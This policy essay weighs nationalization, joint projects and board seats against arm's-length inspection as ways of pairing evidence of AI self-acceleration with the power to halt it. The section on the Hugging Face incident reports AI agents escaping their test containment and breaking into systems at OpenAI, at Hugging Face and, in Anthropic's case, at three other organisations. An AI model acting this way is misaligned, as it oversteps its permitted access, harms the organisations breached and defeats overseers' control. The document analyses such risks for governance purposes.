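# Should governments own or co-govern frontier AI companies so that those who see AI accelerating can also stop it?

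## Who sees the signs of accelerating AI, and who can order a stop

Frontier AI companies, also called frontier labs, develop the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their engineers now use existing models for much of the work of building new ones. Some of these engineers expect this to lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

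Such a loop could bring fast progress in science and medicine. It could also leave people unable to understand or control the resulting systems, so many want someone to have stopping power, meaning the legal and practical ability to halt or slow a model's training, internal use or release. The debate over government ownership arises because staff at a few companies have the best evidence of how fast AI is speeding up its own development, while governments have most of the legal power to order a stop. Some people conclude that one body should have both, and want governments to own the companies, run projects jointly with them or take voting seats on their boards. Others think inspection and regulation are enough, without the state owning or helping to run the companies.

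### What the evidence consists of

Acceleration evidence means observations showing that AI is speeding up the development of better AI. A company can measure the share of its code or research that models produce, and compare how long its experiments take with and without AI help. It can also test a model that it has not released, and may never release, on its own researchers' work.

Public tests show only part of the acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can finish on its own, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. The tests measure what a model can do, but not how much faster its maker is working because of it. Anthropic argued that measuring that speedup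 requires data from inside the companies.

Companies also tend to use a new model internally before they sell it. Matteo Pistillo of the evaluation group Apollo Research noted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. He added that researchers commonly assume the models a company keeps for internal use are often the most capable at any given time. AI progress can therefore start to accelerate, and the acceleration can show up in the company's own records, while outsiders are still evaluating the previous generation of models.

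### Anthropic's June 2026 report

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published some of those records in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code measure quantity, though, and Favaro and Clark called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. In March the company asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using the model Mythos Preview with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects the truth was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI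 helps them.

Anthropic tests each new model on experimental work by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code had, so they don't show how much faster a real training run would be. They are more useful for comparing one model with the next.

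In a separate trial, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

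People still lead AI in deciding what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the human or the AI proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. That sample favors the models, because every human choice in it had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Their win rate on a random sample would presumably be somewhere between these results.

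Some of the reaction concerned Anthropic's motives. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public just as it warned the world about its own technology and urged an industrywide pause. Favaro and Clark's position was more conditional. They wrote that the world should have the option to pause, and that Anthropic expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described the report as tracking productivity gains in Anthropic's own software engineering, which is much less than self-improvement.

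One technical objection is that choosing the right problems matters most, and Claude is weakest at it. Favaro and Clark replied that big ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. They conceded that human review had already become a new bottleneck because Claude produced code faster than people could check it.

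A harder problem is that Anthropic picked the measures, gathered the data and used Claude as the judge in some tests. Its openness about their weaknesses makes the figures more believable, but readers outside the company cannot reproduce them. A government deciding in June 2026 whether AI was accelerating dangerously would have relied heavily on what one company chose to publish.

### Who knew what in the Hugging Face incident

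Knowledge can be slow to spread within a company and to reach people outside it. In July 2026, during internal security tests at OpenAI, AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

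- Late May: an internal OpenAI team sees early signs that agents are breaking their restrictions.
- 5 July: OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an outage. The leaders handling it do not see the wider problem that the May signs pointed to, and testing later resumes.
- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in. It also reports the matter to law enforcement.
- 19 July: OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and staff begin stopping the tests.
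- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators connect their own agents to the break-in.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its involvement to the public.
- 23 July: The National (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether anyone notified the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. The FBI declines to comment.

The victim of the hack contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its agent was responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The public disclosure came about eight weeks after the first internal observation. OpenAI blamed poor escalation, saying that one team had seen the signs but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand them. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to raise an alarm and who can halt a run.

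### What governments can already order

The companies can stop their own work, and they can do it more precisely than governments can. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

In the United States, the most forceful government tool for stopping an AI model so far has been export control, the rules on passing sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter about its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice,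 so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported.

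So a government that owned no part of Anthropic took two of its leading models off the market worldwide in a day. Its legal right to do so is less clear. Commerce has long used such letters to block sales to particular foreign buyers, but a ban covering every foreigner everywhere was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The article also reported speculation that the government was singling out a company already in dispute with the Pentagon. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. A customer has sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

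This kind of order covers release, but it restricts internal use and training only for foreign staff, so American employees could have continued both. As far as is known, evidence of accelerating AI played no part in the order. Officials acted because another company had reported to them a flaw in a product already on sale.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put government orders first. It also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden relied on the Act in a 2023 executive order that made developers report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act's main purpose is to get things produced, and it contains no plain power to forbid a release or halt a company's internal use of a model. A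 president might try to use the power to allocate facilities to divert computing capacity from a training run, but that would be a new and contestable reading of the law.

The European Union has the most explicit powers on paper. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules, in force since 10 August, on how a company must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Under the European Commission's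 *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. It may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

Restricting, withdrawing and recalling apply to products on a market, so a developer could comply by leaving Europe and keep using the model at home. The Act covers training only by requiring companies that plan to sell a model to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout its development. This duty falls well short of giving a regulator the power to halt a training run.

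Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The obligations begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then. But a model used inside a company is usually part of a larger system with tools and permissions. Under the Act's explanatory text, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The same text exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo argues that the Act arguably covers internal use unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research and development. The hardest case is therefore a model that a company keeps to speed up AI research, which is also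 the case that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

The Hugging Face incident has turned this into a practical dispute. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. One of Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office sent these formal requests after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered earlier were not enough. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such testing beyond the Act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

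Governments can therefore get a model off the market, at least for a while, but none of these powers clearly lets them halt a training run or stop a company from using its own model to build the next one.

### The forms of state control

Several proposals aim to close that gap by giving one body both the evidence of acceleration and the power to stop it. Nationalization transfers ownership of a company to the state, with or without the company's consent. As owner, the government could replace the managers or tell them to stop. In a joint project, government and companies run a development programme under shared control, and the companies can stay privately owned.

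A state director is a voting member of a company's board whom a government chooses. The other directors can outvote a single state director, unless the company's rules give that seat special rights. A golden share lets its holder veto specified decisions, however small the holding. If those decisions included releasing new models, a government with a golden share could block a release, but the veto alone would not entitle it to see what the company's researchers see.

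The alternative is arm's-length oversight, in which a government supervises a company without owning it or helping to run it. This might involve new legislation and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company's systems and staff.

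## The argument for putting evidence and stopping power in one body

Merging means placing acceleration evidence and stopping power in one body. Nationalization, joint projects and state directors are different ways of trying to do this, but they rest on the same argument. It has six premises:

1. Acceleration evidence is private, and the best of it is inside a few companies.
2. Those companies have reasons to understate it, because alarming evidence could lead a government to stop their work.
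3. Handing evidence over to a government takes time.
4. Acceleration may leave little time to act.
5. Only merging removes the gap between the people who have the evidence and the people who can order a stop.
6. The gain from merging exceeds its cost.

### Which premises are factual

The evidence is mostly private, though outsiders can still measure a good deal by testing released models.

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate acceleration and to understate it. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in June, gains from looking far ahead of its rivals. But companies are more tempted to understate acceleration when an honest report would probably lead to an order to stop, so a government might stop receiving honest reports once it starts acting on them.

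Handovers are slow at present. More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The claim that acceleration may leave little time is a forecast. The mere possibility, though easy to accept, is only weak support for putting evidence and stopping power in one body. The more likely a fast acceleration is, the stronger the case for merging them despite the drawbacks.

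The claim that only a single body can close the gap between evidence and stopping power is about how institutions work, and one good alternative would refute it. Whether combining them is worthwhile is a judgement, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much state power to accept in exchange for a quicker stop.

Someone could accept that the evidence is private, slanted, slow to arrive and urgent, and conclude only that regulators need embedded evaluators. The case for putting evidence and stopping power in one body depends on the other two premises.

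### What a late handover means

An outside team produced the most useful figure for working out what is lost by a delay. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. It tested 20 models on eight problems typical of AI development, such as selecting training data. Each model specified the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a common AI chip. The study also had 24 human experts work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. A model that matched that attempt's score in half the computing time counted as twice as efficient.

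The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The 95% confidence interval for the recent doubling time is wide, from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

The table shows how much models would improve while a government waited 30, 180 or 360 days for a company's evidence, if improvement continued at this rate. The growth factor is 2^(delay ÷ doubling time). The last column applies the same formula to the quality of the models' final results, which improved much more slowly.

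| Delay | Growth in efficiency | Range from the confidence interval | Growth in quality of final results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 times | 1.1 to 1.5 times | 1.05 times |
| 180 days | 3.9 times | 2.3 to 11 times | 1.3 times |
| 360 days | 15 times | 5 to 124 times | 1.8 times |

A government might learn with a 180-day delay that a company's best model is 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. By then, the company's newest model would be about nine times as efficient. With a 30-day delay, it would be about 2.9 times as efficient, and with a 360-day delay, about 35 times. A 180-day delay is realistic because OpenAI had GPT-4 for about that long before releasing it. The 360-day estimate is the least certain because the faster trend was only about ten months old when Jaffe and Sherburn published it.

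A government that knows its information is late can compensate by acting earlier. If it wanted to step in at 2.3 times the expert standard and expected a 180-day delay, it could set its trigger at about 0.6 times. But it would sometimes stop work that would never have become dangerous, and it would struggle to choose the margin because the growth it had to allow for could be anywhere from twofold to elevenfold. With a 30-day delay, the trigger could be about 1.8 times the standard, so faster inspection would recover much of the lost time without any change of ownership.

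Putting evidence and stopping power in one body would not remove all of the delay either. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own investigators made the connection only near the end of the eight weeks before disclosure. A state owner relying on the same staff would have waited almost as long as the public did.

### Why one measure is not the pace of AI

Choosing experiments efficiently is only one part of AI progress. On the same problems, the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. By that measure, a 180-day delay hides about 30% growth, which is much less alarming than a near-quadrupling.

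The problems also had clear scores and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they retested fell by roughly half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. They did not test whether models can pick a problem worth solving. An AI model they used to classify 540 of the final submissions found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. Progress could slow if further gains require original ideas.

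The test may also understate progress in other ways. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so the model might have done better with an equal budget. Companies also run many experiments in parallel on far larger systems, where AI's efficiency could be growing faster than on one chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI research might speed itself up, and assumed that the trend held for research judgement as a whole. Under that assumption, the share of simulations in which better research judgement alone produced ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations.

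They also tried an economic model of recursive self-improvement. Progress sustained itself under most plausible assumptions if AI did all the research, but not if a third of research spending still went to people and experiments took more than about 30% of the total. There is therefore a serious possibility of having little time. How likely that is depends partly on how much work people still do inside the companies, which the companies know better than anyone else.

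### Why a biased adviser's reports lose detail

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed adviser whose aims differ from the decision-maker's in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. A simple version of the paper's model can be used to compare merging evidence and stopping power in one body with the alternatives. The numbers below are illustrative and do not measure any real company or government.

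Suppose the right pace of AI development is a number between 0, a full stop, and 1, full speed, with every value equally likely. The company knows this number, but an arm's-length state does not. Someone picks a pace, and the loss is the square of the gap between that pace and the right one. The company always wants a pace higher than the right one by b, its bias, while the state has no bias.

When b = 0.1, the company would add 0.1 to every exact figure if the state believed them, and the state would soon stop believing them. The state can still believe a cruder report, in which the company says only whether the right pace is below or above 0.3. The state then picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right pace is exactly 0.3, the company would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. The company prefers 0.15 when the right pace is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above, so it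 has no reason to lie.

There is no room for a third range. For honest reporting to hold, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, and three such ranges would add up to more than 1. In general, the number of ranges N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. The average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first term is what the state would lose with N equal ranges, and the second is the extra loss because the ranges are unequal. With b = 0.1, there are two ranges and the loss is 0.031. With b = 0.4, there is only one range, so the company's reports carry no information. The state picks 0.5 whatever it hears, and its loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

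### Comparing the arrangements

If the state leaves the decision to the company, the pace is always too high by b, and the loss is b². If the state and the company merge, we assume the state sees everything the company sees. But ownership also gives the state a bias of its own, s, perhaps because it comes to want the revenue or the military advantage. The pace is then always off by s, and the loss is s². If the state stays outside and sends inspectors, it remains somewhat uncertain about the right pace, and the average loss is the variance of that uncertainty, v.

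| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| The state decides, relying on the company's reports | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The state owns the company, with s = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| The state owns the company, with s = 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| The state decides after an inspection | v | v |

When the company's bias is small, merging gains nothing over leaving the company alone. A state owner with a bias of 0.1 matches the company's own result, and one with a bias of 0.3 does nine times worse. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly found that a decision-maker does better by handing control to an informed agent than by relying on the agent's reports, unless the conflict between their aims is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the version used here, delegation stops being the better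 choice at a bias of about 0.29. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which counts against proposals to give a government a veto without the evidence to use it well.

When the company's bias is 0.4, merging looks much better, provided the owner's bias is small. An owner with a bias of 0.1 cuts the loss from 0.083 to 0.010, but one with a bias of 0.3 raises it to 0.090, so an unbiased state that knows nothing and picks 0.5 would do better.

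Merging beats inspection only if s² is less than v, which means the owner's bias must be smaller than the typical error that remains after an inspection. If the owner's bias is 0.1, s² is 0.01. Inspection is then slightly better if inspectors can place the right pace in the correct third of the scale, which leaves a variance of 0.0093, but worse if they can only identify the correct half, which leaves 0.021. If the bias is 0.3, s² is 0.09 and inspection is always better, because even inspectors who learned nothing would leave a variance of only 0.083.

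The state can also set a ceiling in advance and let the company choose any pace below it. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the loss under the best ceiling as b² − 4b³/3, for a bias b of up to 0.5. With b = 0.1, the best ceiling is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0087, slightly less than under an owner with a bias of 0.1. With b = 0.4, the best ceiling is 0.6 and the loss is 0.075, far more than under the owner with a bias of 0.1 but less than under one with a bias of 0.3. A ceiling requires neither acceleration evidence nor ownership, but the government must be able to check the company's actual pace and be willing to refuse its requests for exceptions.

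A neutral mediator, who receives the company's report and then recommends an action, would help much less. Jain and Roy's formula for the best possible mediation gives losses of 0.030 and 0.080, barely better than direct reports. Inspectors can do better because they examine the evidence themselves.

### What the model leaves out

A stop order is closer to a yes-or-no decision than to a point on a scale. *Accept or Reject* models a yes-or-no decision made on an adviser's recommendation. If the decision-maker has no information of its own, following the recommendation leads to the same outcome as letting the adviser decide. The adviser recommends some bad projects, but also enough good ones that approving is still sensible. By the same reasoning, the legal power to stop would be worth nothing to a government that knew only what the company told it. This supports the worry about separating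 evidence from stopping power, but it is as much a reason for inspection as for putting both in one body.

In the model, the company can also claim anything it likes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes such models from those in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. In practice, a government can at least partly check training logs and computing records, and if it knows which records should exist, it can treat a missing one as a bad sign.

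A government may also have several advisers. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) describes a case in which two advisers know the same facts and want to avoid the same response. The decision-maker can threaten that response whenever their reports disagree, which makes honesty a stable outcome. A government could likewise threaten two companies with an order to stop, if they had the same evidence and did not collude.

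Several other simplifications matter:

- **Time.** There is one decision and no delay, so the model leaves out the cost that makes merging attractive in the first place.
- **Unequal mistakes.** The model treats stopping too early and too late as equally bad, although losing control of an AI system could be far worse than losing a year of progress.
- **Bias outside ownership.** Companies can lobby a regulator, and a government may want its national companies to lead whether or not it owns them. If an arm's-length state already has a bias r, inspection costs v + r², and the comparison becomes kinder to merging.
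- **Rivals.** Stopping one company may simply hand the lead to another, possibly in another country.
- **Power.** The model puts no price on concentrating control of advanced AI in one government.

The argument's most important assumption is that an owner sees everything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished the right to decide from effective control over the decision. A superior who lacks information tends to approve whatever a subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. Superiors do this more often when they are overloaded or short of time. Fast AI acceleration would therefore weaken the owner's real control, even as it made combining evidence and stopping power more appealing.

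Aghion and Tirole also found that ownership can reduce the flow of information. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from its superior's shares less than an independent agent would, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule it. When their aims are close, subordination can encourage communication. But the independent agent in their model cannot be overruled, whereas a regulator with stopping power could overrule a private company. That company would therefore have the same reason to withhold information as one the government owned.

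Even full access would not settle every question. Anthropic built a test from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals, and estimated that researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Judging whether a training run has become dangerous is presumably at least as hard.

If the owner has bias s and is left with uncertainty of variance w, the loss from merging is s² + w, and merging beats inspection only if that loss is less than v. An owner who learns no more than an inspector would can therefore never do better than one. State owners have sometimes failed to learn what their own organisations knew, and an owner who still relies on the managers' word can do worse than an outsider. Suppose the managers' bias is 0.4 and the owner's is 0.1. Their aims differ by 0.3, which is too much for any report to be credible. The owner has to decide without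 the managers' information and adds its own bias, for a loss of 0.093, compared with 0.083 for an unbiased outsider. If both biases were 0.1, the managers could safely tell the owner everything, and together they would choose a pace 0.1 too fast.

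## The case for full government ownership

Nationalization would be the most direct way to give one body both the evidence that AI is accelerating and the power to stop it. As owner, the government could halt a company's training or internal use of its models, which no existing US law clearly lets it do. It would also own the company's records, test results and unreleased models.

Some supporters believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, is too dangerous to leave to private companies. Others want the public to share the wealth that AI creates, or object to a few rich people controlling an important technology. Only the safety argument requires that the people who see AI accelerating also be able to stop it. Government ownership could achieve the other two goals even if no official ever looked at the evidence of acceleration.

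### The argument from safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

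Aschenbrenner thought regulation might work if AI developed slowly. If it accelerated quickly, he expected the situation to change every week and the decisions to resemble those of a war. In his example, someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months because safety measurements on the latest model look ambiguous, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. The decision requires both the measurements, which the company would have, and the intelligence reports, which the government would have. This strengthens the case for merging AI companies with the government.

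He also argued that competition could push every company to race ahead. A country in the lead could use some of that lead to work on safety, but only if its companies slowed down together. A single owner could make them slow down, but a regulator with authority over all of them could too. This is therefore a better argument for national authority than for state ownership.

Aschenbrenner thought security alone was almost enough to justify a government project. He doubted that any private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and a US pause would achieve little if China had a copy. But defence contractors guard secrets under government supervision without belonging to the state. Aschenbrenner said the project need not involve literal nationalization, and he compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.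 He did insist on a government chain of command, because he did not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control what he expected to be the most powerful military technology.

Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, called for a federal "Humane AI Commission" to take control of the most advanced models in a 2023 Politico essay, which Portside republished as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. AI experts would run the commission, with as little political interference as possible. He based the idea on the Atomic Energy Commission, which President Truman created in 1946. Under that commission, according to *To Whom Does the World Belong* (2024), the government owned the essential nuclear technology and outsourced most of the work. A similar AI commission could own the models while company engineers continued to build them.

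Jennings rejected the alternatives to full government ownership. He thought a pause would mainly benefit China, and he compared leaving AI to the market with letting Westinghouse have the atomic bomb. He also thought existing agencies could not change their rules fast enough.

Jennings had little faith in transparency laws either. In 2014, a colleague showed their image-recognition system a photo of his son, whose face was not in its training data. Out of 14,000 stored faces, the system picked the father's as the third-closest match, although nobody had taught it to notice family resemblance and Jennings could see none. He had full access to the code, the data and the patents, but he never found out how the system did this. Nationalization could run into the same problem, since a commission could own a model and still not understand it. The commission could judge acceleration more easily,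 because it could track experiment results and staff output without having to explain how the model works.

Jennings has since moved towards outside oversight. According to Ufberg's June 2026 Fast Company article, *What AI nationalization could really look like*, Jennings now wants experts to review the most powerful models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Companies would still own and develop the models. In 2023 he criticised such approval systems as a burden on small companies.

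### How Aschenbrenner's forecast has fared

The US government has become much more involved in AI since 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In June, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* described the result as "state access without formal state control".

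However, the companies have not merged, and the government has not taken over any of them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March that nationalization didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reported. In July, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (Masnick, 2026) cited reports that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5% stake, which is far too small for control. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

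Aschenbrenner's deadline is up to two years away, so his forecast could still come true. He was right that national security officials would take a close interest in AI. So far, though, they have mostly wanted to use the models or keep them from the wrong users, and have shown much less interest in controlling how fast companies develop the next ones.

The Cairo Review expects the government to keep adding controls and to consider a full takeover only if those controls fail or a crisis occurs. One of the triggers it lists is a major training run or jump in capability that officials learn about too late. A hidden acceleration would fit that description, but it could not act as a trigger until officials discovered it.

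### The arguments from democracy and wealth

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should nationalize the two companies if they fail. They say the companies might never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while open-source and Chinese competitors give away similar ones. The companies could collapse even though many people find their products useful.

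In that case, Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the other part, the computing centres, like electricity or water utilities. Schneier and Sanders hope that public ownership would make the models more open and keep advertisers from influencing them. It could also end the waste of several companies training similar models at once.

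None of this depends on recursive self-improvement. Schneier and Sanders call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful" and would limit training according to its costs and public benefits. Their laboratories might therefore slow AI down, but for reasons unrelated to evidence that AI is accelerating. The condition for their plan has also not been met, since investors valued Anthropic at well over $1 trillion when it went public three months later.

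In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cited an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that people outside the companies cannot tell whether insiders are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

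That complaint is about hidden evidence, but nationalization would give the evidence to officials, who might not share it with the public. Ackerman's main concern is who rules, and when he republished the essay as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he called nationalization a question of sovereignty and said the owners should get nothing. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund is more about sharing wealth.

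### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would do

In September 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that mentions nationalization. S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would make developers of advanced AI systems join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and explain how they trained it.

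A developer that refused, or that deployed a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. That minimum comes to $365 million a year, about 0.02% of Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading. The bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be much larger.

The department would have 360 days after the bill became law to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would have to cover what the tests had found about models' ability to automate AI development, so the law would require some evidence about AI acceleration to reach the government.

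The programme would also have to propose ways of "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This would only require officials to study nationalization, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out. A later draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn uses the same phrase, according to the Cairo Review, which treats it as an early sign of contingency planning.

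The bill would leave the government better informed but without the power to stop a dangerous model. Once a developer had joined the programme and supplied what the department asked for, it could deploy its model whatever the tests showed.

The bill has two other important gaps. The first is that its ban applies only to deployment, which it defines as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. A company could train a model and set it to work on AI research without deploying it. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, supports the bill in its article *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regrets that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use.

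The duty to hand over information on request is somewhat broader than the ban because it does not depend on deployment, and a company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a large training run. But officials would need to know what to ask for. The bill also defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with a certain amount of computing, so it is unclear whether an unfinished model would count.

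The other gap is that the bill covers only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than that. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as earlier training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might still exceed the threshold.

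The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly powerful models. A threshold based on how well a model does AI research would follow acceleration more closely.

### How a takeover would work in law

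Eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use, covers company shares as well as land. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means fair market value. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a company with 100 million identical shares worth $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and control the board. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would violate the Constitution unless the owners agreed to it.

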